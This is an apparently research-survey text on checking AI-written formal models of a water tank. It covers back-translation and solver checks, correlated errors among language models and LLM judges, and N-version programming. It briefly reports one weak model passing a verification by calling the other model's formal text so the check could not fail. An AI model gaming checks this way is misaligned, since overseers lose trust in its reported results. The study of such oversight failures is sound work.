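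Yu and colleagues found that back-translation did worse than a direct judge on statements that AI systems had written from Chinese university entrance exam problems. Back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, and the direct judge had 0.85. F1 combines how many of a method's verdicts are right with how many cases it finds, and a perfect method scores 1. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites may account for some of the difference. Still, this test is closer to the situation of an AI checking AI-written text.

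Yu and colleagues scored higher still, at 0.92, by splitting each problem into its premises and conclusions. One language model lists these, and another grades how well the formal text matches each item. A single major mismatch reduces the formal text's total score to zero. The method could suit world models, since a long list of assumptions is easier to compare item by item than all at once, but it can only grade items that appear in the source.

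### A round trip with a solver

In the work on Texas statutes, a logic solver replaces the judge. It compares a rule's first formalization with the one the language model writes from the back-translation. If the two aren't equivalent, the solver can produce a situation in which they differ. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* describes this test on 227 rules, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt, depending on the statute and the language model.

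When the two versions disagree, a language model diagnoses which translation first changed the meaning, and the system redoes that translation and the ones after it. The loop stops when the two versions agree or after three attempts.

To see whether agreement indicates faithfulness, the researchers used a small, separate language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as drifting if this model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. After repair, rules that failed the solver's check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. An expert who didn't know the solver's results examined 25 rules and found a detail wrong in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the difference is in the same direction.

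About 16% of the passing rules still drifted. The repair loop doesn't appear to have made agreement less meaningful, though this did happen when AlphaVerus ran without its filters. Across both language models and both statutes, 258 of 453 formalizations passed before repair and 378 passed afterwards, and 15.1% of the passing rules drifted both times.

The solver can determine exactly whether the two formalizations agree, but not whether either matches the original rule. The model writes the second formalization from the back-translation, so if it makes a mistake in the first and then translates accurately in both directions, the two will agree. A mismatch is still informative, presumably because rules that confuse a model in one translation tend to confuse it in the others.

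Suppose the plant's rules require the drain to stay open until the level has been below 80 for ten minutes, and the first formalization omits the ten minutes. The back-translation then requires the drain to stay open only until the level is below 80. The second formalization has the same omission, so the solver confirms that the two formalizations match. A judge that compares the back-translation with the original English rule, as in claimcheck, should notice the missing ten minutes.

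A misreading can get past both methods. Suppose staff clean the tank's drain filter every two weeks, but it clogs after ten days without cleaning.

1. The plant manual says, "Staff clean the drain filter biweekly."
2. The AI takes "biweekly" to mean twice a week, and writes a rule that cleanings are never more than four days apart.
3. The back-translation reads, "Staff clean the drain filter at least once every four days."
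4. The AI formalizes this sentence and gets the same rule. The solver confirms that the two versions are equivalent.
5. The same AI, as judge, compares "biweekly" with "at least once every four days". It again takes the word to mean twice a week, and approves.

The verifier can now prove that the filter never clogs. The model passed the compiler, solver, judge and verifier, and all four worked correctly, but the result depends on one reading of one word. Checking the model against the filter's cleaning log would have revealed the mistake.

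### Does it help if another model made the mistake?

People often find it easier to see errors in someone else's work, and the Texas experiment offers a hint that language models might too. When GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own failures, it blamed the first formalization in 83% of traffic-rule failures and 97% of wildlife-rule failures. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 make the diagnoses, while GPT-5.2 still did all the translating and repairing. The number of traffic rules that passed rose from 124 to 136 out of 150, and wildlife rules from 60 to 72 out of 76.

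This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was especially bad at finding its own errors. The original instructions told it to examine the three translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked it to consider all three together, the share of first diagnoses that blamed the first formalization fell from 84% to 9% on traffic rules. Claude may also be better at this task. To separate these explanations, one would have to show a model the same error twice, once as its own work and once as another model's.

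Amster and Baker cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own output when judging it. But when they used Gemini 3.7 Flash as both translator and judge, the scores changed by at most 1.1 points. Gemini hadn't written the formal texts it was checking, however.

A model may also get a second attempt right without any feedback. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems, and it succeeded on between 56% and 58% each time. It solved 439 problems at least once but only 202 all three times. For the 237 problems it solved once or twice, comparing its specifications could have revealed a mistake. For the other 142, all three specifications were wrong, and comparing them would help only if they were wrong in different ways.

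## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found this in multiple-choice questions, numerical estimates, judgements of other models' answers, and computer programs. None of these studies had several AI systems model the same physical system, so we have to infer how far the results apply to world models.

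### Why raw agreement misleads

Two systems make *correlated errors* when they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Counting how often they are both right or both wrong doesn't measure this, because accurate models will often match even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two language models each answer 90% of a test's questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% of the test. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy will match on only 50%.

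One solution is to consider only the questions both models get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. Another is to calculate how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree, and measure how much more often the real models agree.

Both methods leave open the possibility that two models fail together without having anything special in common, because some questions are hard for everyone and some have a wrong answer that tempts everyone. This explanation would not help an engineer who relies on a second AI system as a check, but it would affect whether we should expect the same overlap on other tasks.

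### Hundreds of models, the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of language models on the questions that both models got wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford.

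On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 13%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

A third test used a task with no answer options. Twenty language models rated how well a résumé fits a job description, for 1,800 combinations, and the researchers rated 450 combinations themselves. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings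 are subjective, so part of this correlation may come from peculiarities of the human raters.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic adds to a pair's agreement on wrong answers when the others stay fixed. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last row is the sum of the effects of each model's accuracy and of their combination.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
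|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a typical pair with nothing in common | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. Together, the characteristics in the regression explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

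On Helm, which includes many of the large commercial models, accuracy matters far more than company in how often two models make the same mistakes. Two very accurate models from different companies share more wrong answers there than two average models from the same company. An engineer who wants a second opinion from an unrelated model would naturally choose a rival company's best one, but these figures suggest that this removes less of the overlap than one might hope.

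### Judges that share the mistake

Correlated errors distort the results when one language model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested this by grading the other models against the answers of each company's most accurate model. Suppose the judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge missed. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the average rate on Helm, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

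The judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and in some cases overstated the accuracy of their own company's models by a lot. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Using a judge's own answers as the answer key is a crude way to grade. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges decide whether 39 language models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right, without seeing the solutions. To test whether judges favour models that resemble them, the researchers needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate.

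Their measure is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 90% accurate on questions with four options, expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree 88% of the time, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. Unrelated models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

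The more a model resembled the judge on this measure, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the nine judges. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but when the researchers held the graded model's accuracy fixed, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges also favoured models from other companies that made mistakes like their own.

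The same thing could happen when a language model reviews a formal text. A judge from another company would have caught the misreading of "biweekly" in the drain-filter rule only if it had read the word differently.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held for both sets of questions and within individual subjects.

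### Do the newest models still share their mistakes?

The best evidence on current models comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). In its experiments, models chose the better of two responses to the same prompt. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the response labelled as better about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small models with freely available weights were right only 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was lower, at 0.20.

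With an error correlation of 0.56, two judges that each err on 8% of the pairs would both err on almost 5% of them, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would err on about 0.6% of the pairs.

Whether judges came from the same company made hardly any difference to how strongly their errors correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The average between a leading judge and a small one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues suspect that similarly capable models share more errors, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

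Part of the correlation between models' errors may come from mistakes in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, which make few real mistakes.

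Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, and that two judges each pick the better response 97% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Each judge will seem to be wrong on 7.7% of the pairs, mostly where the judge is right and the label is wrong. The correlation between these apparent errors is 0.59, even though the judges share no real mistakes beyond chance. A 5% error rate in labels is plausible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited its own answer key for a different kind of test and flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong.

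Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this check for the weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect of a few wrong labels. On a second test set, about the safety of responses, GPT, Claude and Grok matched the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. On this set, the three judges may agree with each other, but not with the labellers, about what makes a response better.

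*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, correcting for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, then subtracted the agreement this would produce. Some shared error remained, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction doesn't remove the effect of questions that are hard for every model, so the real excess over chance may be smaller.

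Tieman and Markou used unrelated text to partly predict which models would fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress well together, the models share patterns of writing. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess shared error as the pairs with the most. The method needs no access to a model's weights or training data, so a buyer could use it to choose a second AI system. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing systems this way makes them more reliable in combination.

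### Shared mistakes in programs and specifications

Researchers can trace a program's failure to its cause, so they depend less on an answer key. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When they ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

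Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. When tested on a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding tools and both failed at least once, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

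Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often not the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through all three is enormous, but a much smaller circle whose diameter joins the two outer points contains them all. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

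This is a mathematical mistake, so a faulty answer key can't explain it. It is also the kind of mistake that leads to error laundering. If one of these agents had written the formal specification and another the program, and both had used the circle through the three points, a verifier would have accepted the program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. They scored how far two programs' failures on the same tests exceeded chance, with 0 for unrelated failures. With the ten ordinary tests they used for each problem, the score can't exceed 3, and it averaged 2.04. In 66% of pairs, shared failures exceeded chance by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also inspected the faults by hand and found that programs with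 different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

In this study the stronger models were less like the others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score of any pair, 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both weak on these problems, scored 2.40. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share. Kim, Goel and their colleagues found the opposite trend in 2025, with correlation rising with accuracy. That trend has held up for answering questions, and for judging in at least one of Hossain and colleagues' two tests, but it may not hold for writing programs. However, most of the twelve models were small or already dated, and programs by the same model still tended to fail together even when the model was strong.

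*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) describes the closest experiment to writing formal models. One language model translated a clinical trial's criteria into a formal specification in Dafny, another wrote a program from the same document, and the verifier checked the program against the specification. Across 96 documents, a model agreed with itself only 59.3% of the time. The most capable pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34.4% of the documents and directly contradicted each other on 42.7%.

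These figures measure how often the models agreed, not how often they made the same mistake. Disagreement is useful because it is a sign that a document is ambiguous or that at least one model misread it. Any shared misreadings are among the 34.4% that matched, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those were right. Some of the agreement was also spurious. In one configuration, a weak model satisfied the specification by calling the other model's formal text from inside its own program, so the check could not fail.

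### Where shared mistakes come from

The human programmers of 1986 shared no training data or base model, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. A hard problem and a shared document can be enough to cause shared failures. Ron and colleagues found that the 1986 specification doesn't settle how a program should compare two angles, and programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they used a different method from the reference program. Two AI systems that model a plant from the same incomplete description will face the same gap.

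Language models also share much of their training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that when four families of models answered questions about 300 writing systems, they deviated from the expected answers in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text on which all four were trained, since the models differ in nearly every other respect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. If shared training data contains a misconception or leaves something out, each model can inherit the same defect without copying from another.

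*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests similar causes for errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two careful forecasters who each give an event a 60% chance have the same error if it doesn't happen, even though neither made a mistake.

A shared base model is a more direct cause of shared mistakes. On Helm, a Llama model that can process images and an earlier text-only model from the same line gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both missed. Outsiders can't always tell that two products are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the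 two models.

Developers also train language models on the output of other models, and this can pass on more than they intend. Goel and colleagues trained large models on labels written by smaller ones. The small model got some test questions right that the large model got wrong even when trained on correct answers. After training on the small model's labels, the large model got 42% of these right, so it had picked up new knowledge. On questions where the small model was wrong and the large one could have been right, the large model still answered 72% correctly, so it adopted at most 28% of the small model's mistakes on those questions.

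The final stages of training may also contribute. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger rise in shared mistakes among models trained to follow instructions. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training on human preferences, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, but the training was too brief to settle the question. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues also found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the architecture behind most language models, may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

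### From exam questions to a model of a tank

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which can produce shared errors that have nothing to do with beliefs about the world. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that across 24 models the strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. An AI system that writes a world model doesn't choose among lettered options, so it can't make this kind of error, but it also doesn't see the right answer in a list.

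Numerical estimates are more like the constants in a world model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that 15 small language models, estimating quantities without answer options, tended to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. The correlations between the models' average errors were 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the trend linked to the size of the quantity. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. If AI systems behave this way when they estimate the worst inflow to the tank in a storm, a second system's estimate may be too low for the same reason as the first.

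None of these experiments tested omissions, which may be the worst case. If one AI system writes that the drain removes 12 units a minute and another writes 14, both are wrong, but the engineer can see that they differ. A constant can have many wrong values, but there is only one way to leave out the valve delay, so two AI systems that both omit it will write drain rules that match exactly, whether the omissions have a common cause or are independent.

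## How much does a second, independently written model help?

A second model of the tank reveals the missing valve delay only if its author includes the delay. *Independent generation* means having a second producer, which shares as little as possible with the first, write the same formal model again. An engineer then compares the two models and investigates any differences. This catches mistakes that only one producer makes, so we need to know how many mistakes they share.

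### The arithmetic of two producers

Suppose that each of two producers writes a faulty model with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Let X be 1 if the original model is faulty and 0 if it isn't, and define Y in the same way for the other model. Both models are faulty when XY is 1, so the probability of this is the average of XY. For any two quantities, the average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance. The averages of X and Y are both p. Their covariance is ρ times their two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

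P(both faulty) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table applies the formula with p = 5%. It assumes the worst case, in which two faulty models always contain the same fault, so comparing them reveals nothing.

| Correlation ρ | Both models faulty | Models disagree | Chance that a model is faulty when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
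| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

A second producer reduces the risk by a factor of 20 if the two producers' errors are unrelated, but only halves it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The leading AI judges in Hossain and colleagues' study had an average error correlation of 0.56, though that was for judging answers, and the figure for world models is unknown. The models also disagree less often as the correlation rises, so an engineer who finds few differences between them may conclude that both are good when they share the same mistakes.

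The effect is larger for a whole model. The earlier model with 100 definitions and a 1% risk of error in each has a 63% chance of containing a mistake. If a second producer's errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one definition is wrong in both models is about 1%. If the two producers' errors on each definition have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 40%.

Adding producers helps less when their estimates are correlated. If n estimates have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) uncorrelated estimates. At ρ = 0.5, two estimates are worth 1.33 uncorrelated ones and nine are worth 1.8. No number of estimates can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

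These formulas need a value for ρ, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written ones fail independently. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

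### Why programmers who never met fail on the same inputs

The assumption that independently written programs fail independently comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and the majority's output counts as correct. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote missile-interceptor programs and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

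In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked them which parts had been hardest.

Some advocates of writing two programs had argued that engineers could test them cheaply by running both on many inputs and counting an output as correct whenever the programs agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments used this method and so could not have detected shared errors. They also cite a report that about half of the practical redundant software systems in Europe contained shared faults. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's own experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misstating what the experiment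 had done.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures can arise without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If we choose two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

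P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty. The programs fail independently only if this variance is zero, meaning that essentially every input is equally hard for programmers as a group.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and half of all programmers get any given one of the other 10% wrong. A program then fails on 5% of inputs on average, but two programs both fail on 2.5% of them, ten times the rate if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is 0.47, although the programmers have nothing in common except the problem.

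In this example, majority voting doesn't help. On a hard input, at least two of three programs fail half the time, so the majority is wrong on 5% of all inputs, as often as a single program. If 60% of programmers got the hard inputs wrong, the majority of three would be wrong on 65% of the hard inputs, and larger groups would do even worse. Accepting an output only when all the programs agree works better. In the original example, all three programs fail together on only 1.25% of inputs, and on the rest they are either all right or visibly disagree.

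The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts by a single AI model. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex 581 specification problems and let it try each one three times. It failed all three times on 142 problems, compared with the roughly 46 expected if all the problems had been equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of a shared error varies from one input to another. For the tank, the correlation averaged over all the rules in a model could be low even if θ is close to 1 for a rule that depends on a fact missing from the manual.

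### What AI-written programs gain from voting

In their 2026 repetition of the missile-interceptor experiment, Ron and colleagues also measured how much voting helps AI-written programs. They tested all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while the majority vote of a group of three failed on an average of 131. The majority vote never failed in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of single programs that never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI agents is useful even though failures are correlated.

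Voting seems to help, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures. In the worst groups, the majority failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed within each of the three programming languages. These are probably the inputs that expose the shared mistake about circles, which remained after voting removed the less common mistakes.

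Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting among programs improves on a single program, as a share of the improvement expected if the same programs failed independently. For groups of five, the share was 44%. It was 24% when one AI model had written all five.

Mixing AI models helped much more than the other changes they tried. For groups of three, the share rose from 27% to 44% when more than one AI model had written the programs. Using more than one programming language raised it from 37% to 44%, and using more than one style of prompt from 41% to 44%. No combination did better than the strongest model on its own. The researchers had first discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests. Among the remaining programs, GPT-OSS's had a reliability of 98%, compared with 97% for the most reliable pair of models. Including the discarded ones, 80% of GPT-OSS's programs were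 fully correct.

The failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, partly because those cases had more tests. The result is still bad for safety, because a storm is an edge case for the tank.

Programs that disagree can still share an error. On a problem about which cells of a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of them made the same mistake of using overall figures, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. An engineer who saw two of these programs disagree might choose the better one without realising that both had misunderstood the problem.

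### Choosing methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989) instead considered programs written by teams required to use different methods. They treated a method as a sequence of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to lead to programs that behave differently.

Suppose that method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x). Then:

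P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* confirms that forced diversity can theoretically do better than independence.

When two world models are built by different methods, the difference that matters most is probably where they get their information. Two AI systems that work from the same plant manual will almost certainly both leave out the valve delay, even if they were trained very differently. A model fitted to the valve's logs would include it, because the logs show the level still rising for a minute after each order to open the drain.

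The logs have gaps too. If no storm has occurred since the plant installed the meter, a model fitted to the logs may assume that the inflow never exceeds 8, whereas the manual may list the pump's maximum as 12. Forced diversity works best when, as here, each source covers a case that is hard for the other. If 10% of cases were hard for each source, meaning that half of the models built from it got them wrong, and no case were hard for both, then two models built from different sources would never be wrong together. Independent errors at the same 5% average rate would coincide on 0.25% of cases. Real sources are unlikely to complement each other completely. For instance, neither the manual nor the logs may cover what the valve does in a storm.

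### What counts as independent

Engineers have rules for this. In its standard 1012 on verification and validation, the professional association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence:

- *Technical independence* means that the people who check the software did not develop it. They have to form their own understanding of the problem and should have their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they have to test that tool for errors that could mask errors in the software.
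- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the budget for the checks.

Regulators and standards generally require all three for software that could cause loss of life. At the other extreme, the developers' colleagues may do the checking. The standard warns that they can overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. A report from the National Academies Press calls independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of checking.

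An AI developer could easily obtain a second model without meeting any of these conditions. If the developer gives the second AI system the original model to read, the system won't form its own understanding of the plant. If the developer reruns that system until it produces a matching model, the match isn't evidence that either model is correct. To prevent this, an outside body could choose who or what writes the second model, decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and publish every disagreement.

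The standard suggests checking reused software by writing a prototype and comparing the results, but it is too optimistic in saying that two independent sources "should be" unlikely to make similar errors. Knight and Leveson had published evidence against this almost two decades earlier. IEEE (2025) has since issued a new edition.

The table compares several ways to obtain a second model of the tank.

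| Producer of the second model | What the comparison can catch | What the two models are likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI model, run again | Misreadings that happen by chance | The AI model's habits and the gaps in the manual |
| An AI model from another family | Habits peculiar to one developer's models | Widespread misconceptions and the gaps in the manual |
| The same AI model, writing in another formal language | Errors caused by the notation | Misunderstandings of the plant |
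| An AI that works from valve logs | Facts that the manual leaves out | Gaps in both the manual and the logs |
| An engineer who knows the plant | Facts that nobody wrote down | Textbook assumptions, and anything the engineer accepts from an AI |

Changing only the formal language is the weakest of the last four options. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote the same specification in three languages, and they call its independence "syntactic only". Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the language still helped a little for the programs they tested.

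Hiding the original model from the second producer takes no extra effort and works with any of these options. It prevents the kind of copying that made GPT-5.5's specification worthless when GPT-5.5 was given only a program's code.

Debugging can also make two models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If engineers correct both tank models against the same test cases, any remaining mistakes will be ones that those cases miss. It would be better to compare the models before correcting either, and to use different test cases for each.

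### How to compare two formal models

Comparing two texts by eye is unreliable, since models that look very different can describe the same behaviour. Computers can compare formal models precisely. Suppose model M was written from the manual and model L from the valve logs. The comparison has four steps:

1. Someone matches the variables. If M records the water in units and L records the height of the water in centimetres, we need a formula that converts one to the other.
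2. A logic solver receives both models and searches for a situation in which they predict different results.
3. If the solver finds one, it returns the situation as a counterexample.
4. If it proves that there is none, the models are equivalent, provided that the matching in step 1 is right.

For the tank, the solver might return a level of 92, an inflow of 8 and a drain that was shut in the previous minute. In model M, the drain opens at once and the predicted level is 90. In model L, the drain stays shut for another minute and the predicted level is 100. The engineer can then check whether the real valve opens at once or a minute later.

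Solvers can determine whether two models are equivalent if both use only simple arithmetic. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so a solver may not reach an answer for complicated models. Engineers can then run both models on many random situations, though this may miss a difference that appears only in rare ones. An error in matching the two models' variables can also create false differences or hide real ones.

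A counterexample shows that at least one of the models is wrong, or that the models use the same word for different things. It doesn't show which model is wrong. Comparing the models would easily expose the misreading of "biweekly" in the drain-filter rule if one AI took it to mean twice a week and another every two weeks. The solver would return a case where a filter has gone ten days without cleaning, which only one of the models allows, and an engineer who saw this would look for the cleaning log.

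An equivalence proof shows that any mistake in one model is also in the other. If both models came from the manual, the solver will prove them equivalent even though both leave out the valve delay. This can make error laundering worse, because the plant manager may now read "proven safe and independently confirmed" when the only evidence about the valve is still one sentence in the manual.

The method has worked on real specifications. Knight and Leveson cite a project on safety software for nuclear reactors, led by Ramamoorthy, in which two people or teams wrote specifications in a formal language and then checked them mathematically for consistency. The checks revealed faults, which the project repaired before anyone wrote the programs.

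Some deployed systems run two programs at once and use their outputs only when they agree. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can continue safely with backup procedures. The Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Both systems have a safe state to fall back on, so they don't need to determine which program is right.

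An engineer with two models of the tank can do something similar by proving the controller safe under both. The controller that opens the drain at 90 fails this test because the tank can overflow under model L. The one that opens it at 84 passes, so the engineer can install it before anyone has worked out which model is right. The only drawback is that the tank is slightly emptier on average. The guarantee fails only if the real tank does something that neither model allows.

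Requiring a controller to be safe under every model is one of the cases in which Littlewood and Miller could say most about how to use diversity. For certain systems that work as long as any one version works, they found an optimal way to divide diversity among the versions. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, there seemed to be no simple result that didn't depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice. The drawback of requiring safety under every model is that each added model rules out more controllers, and with many careless models, none may be left.

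### Many candidate models at once

An AI system can produce many models instead of two and give each a probability, as a machine-learned generator does with causal models at Level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. This is a form of independent generation in which the models disagree in proportion to the system's uncertainty. The verifier can then add up the probabilities of the models under which the controller is safe.

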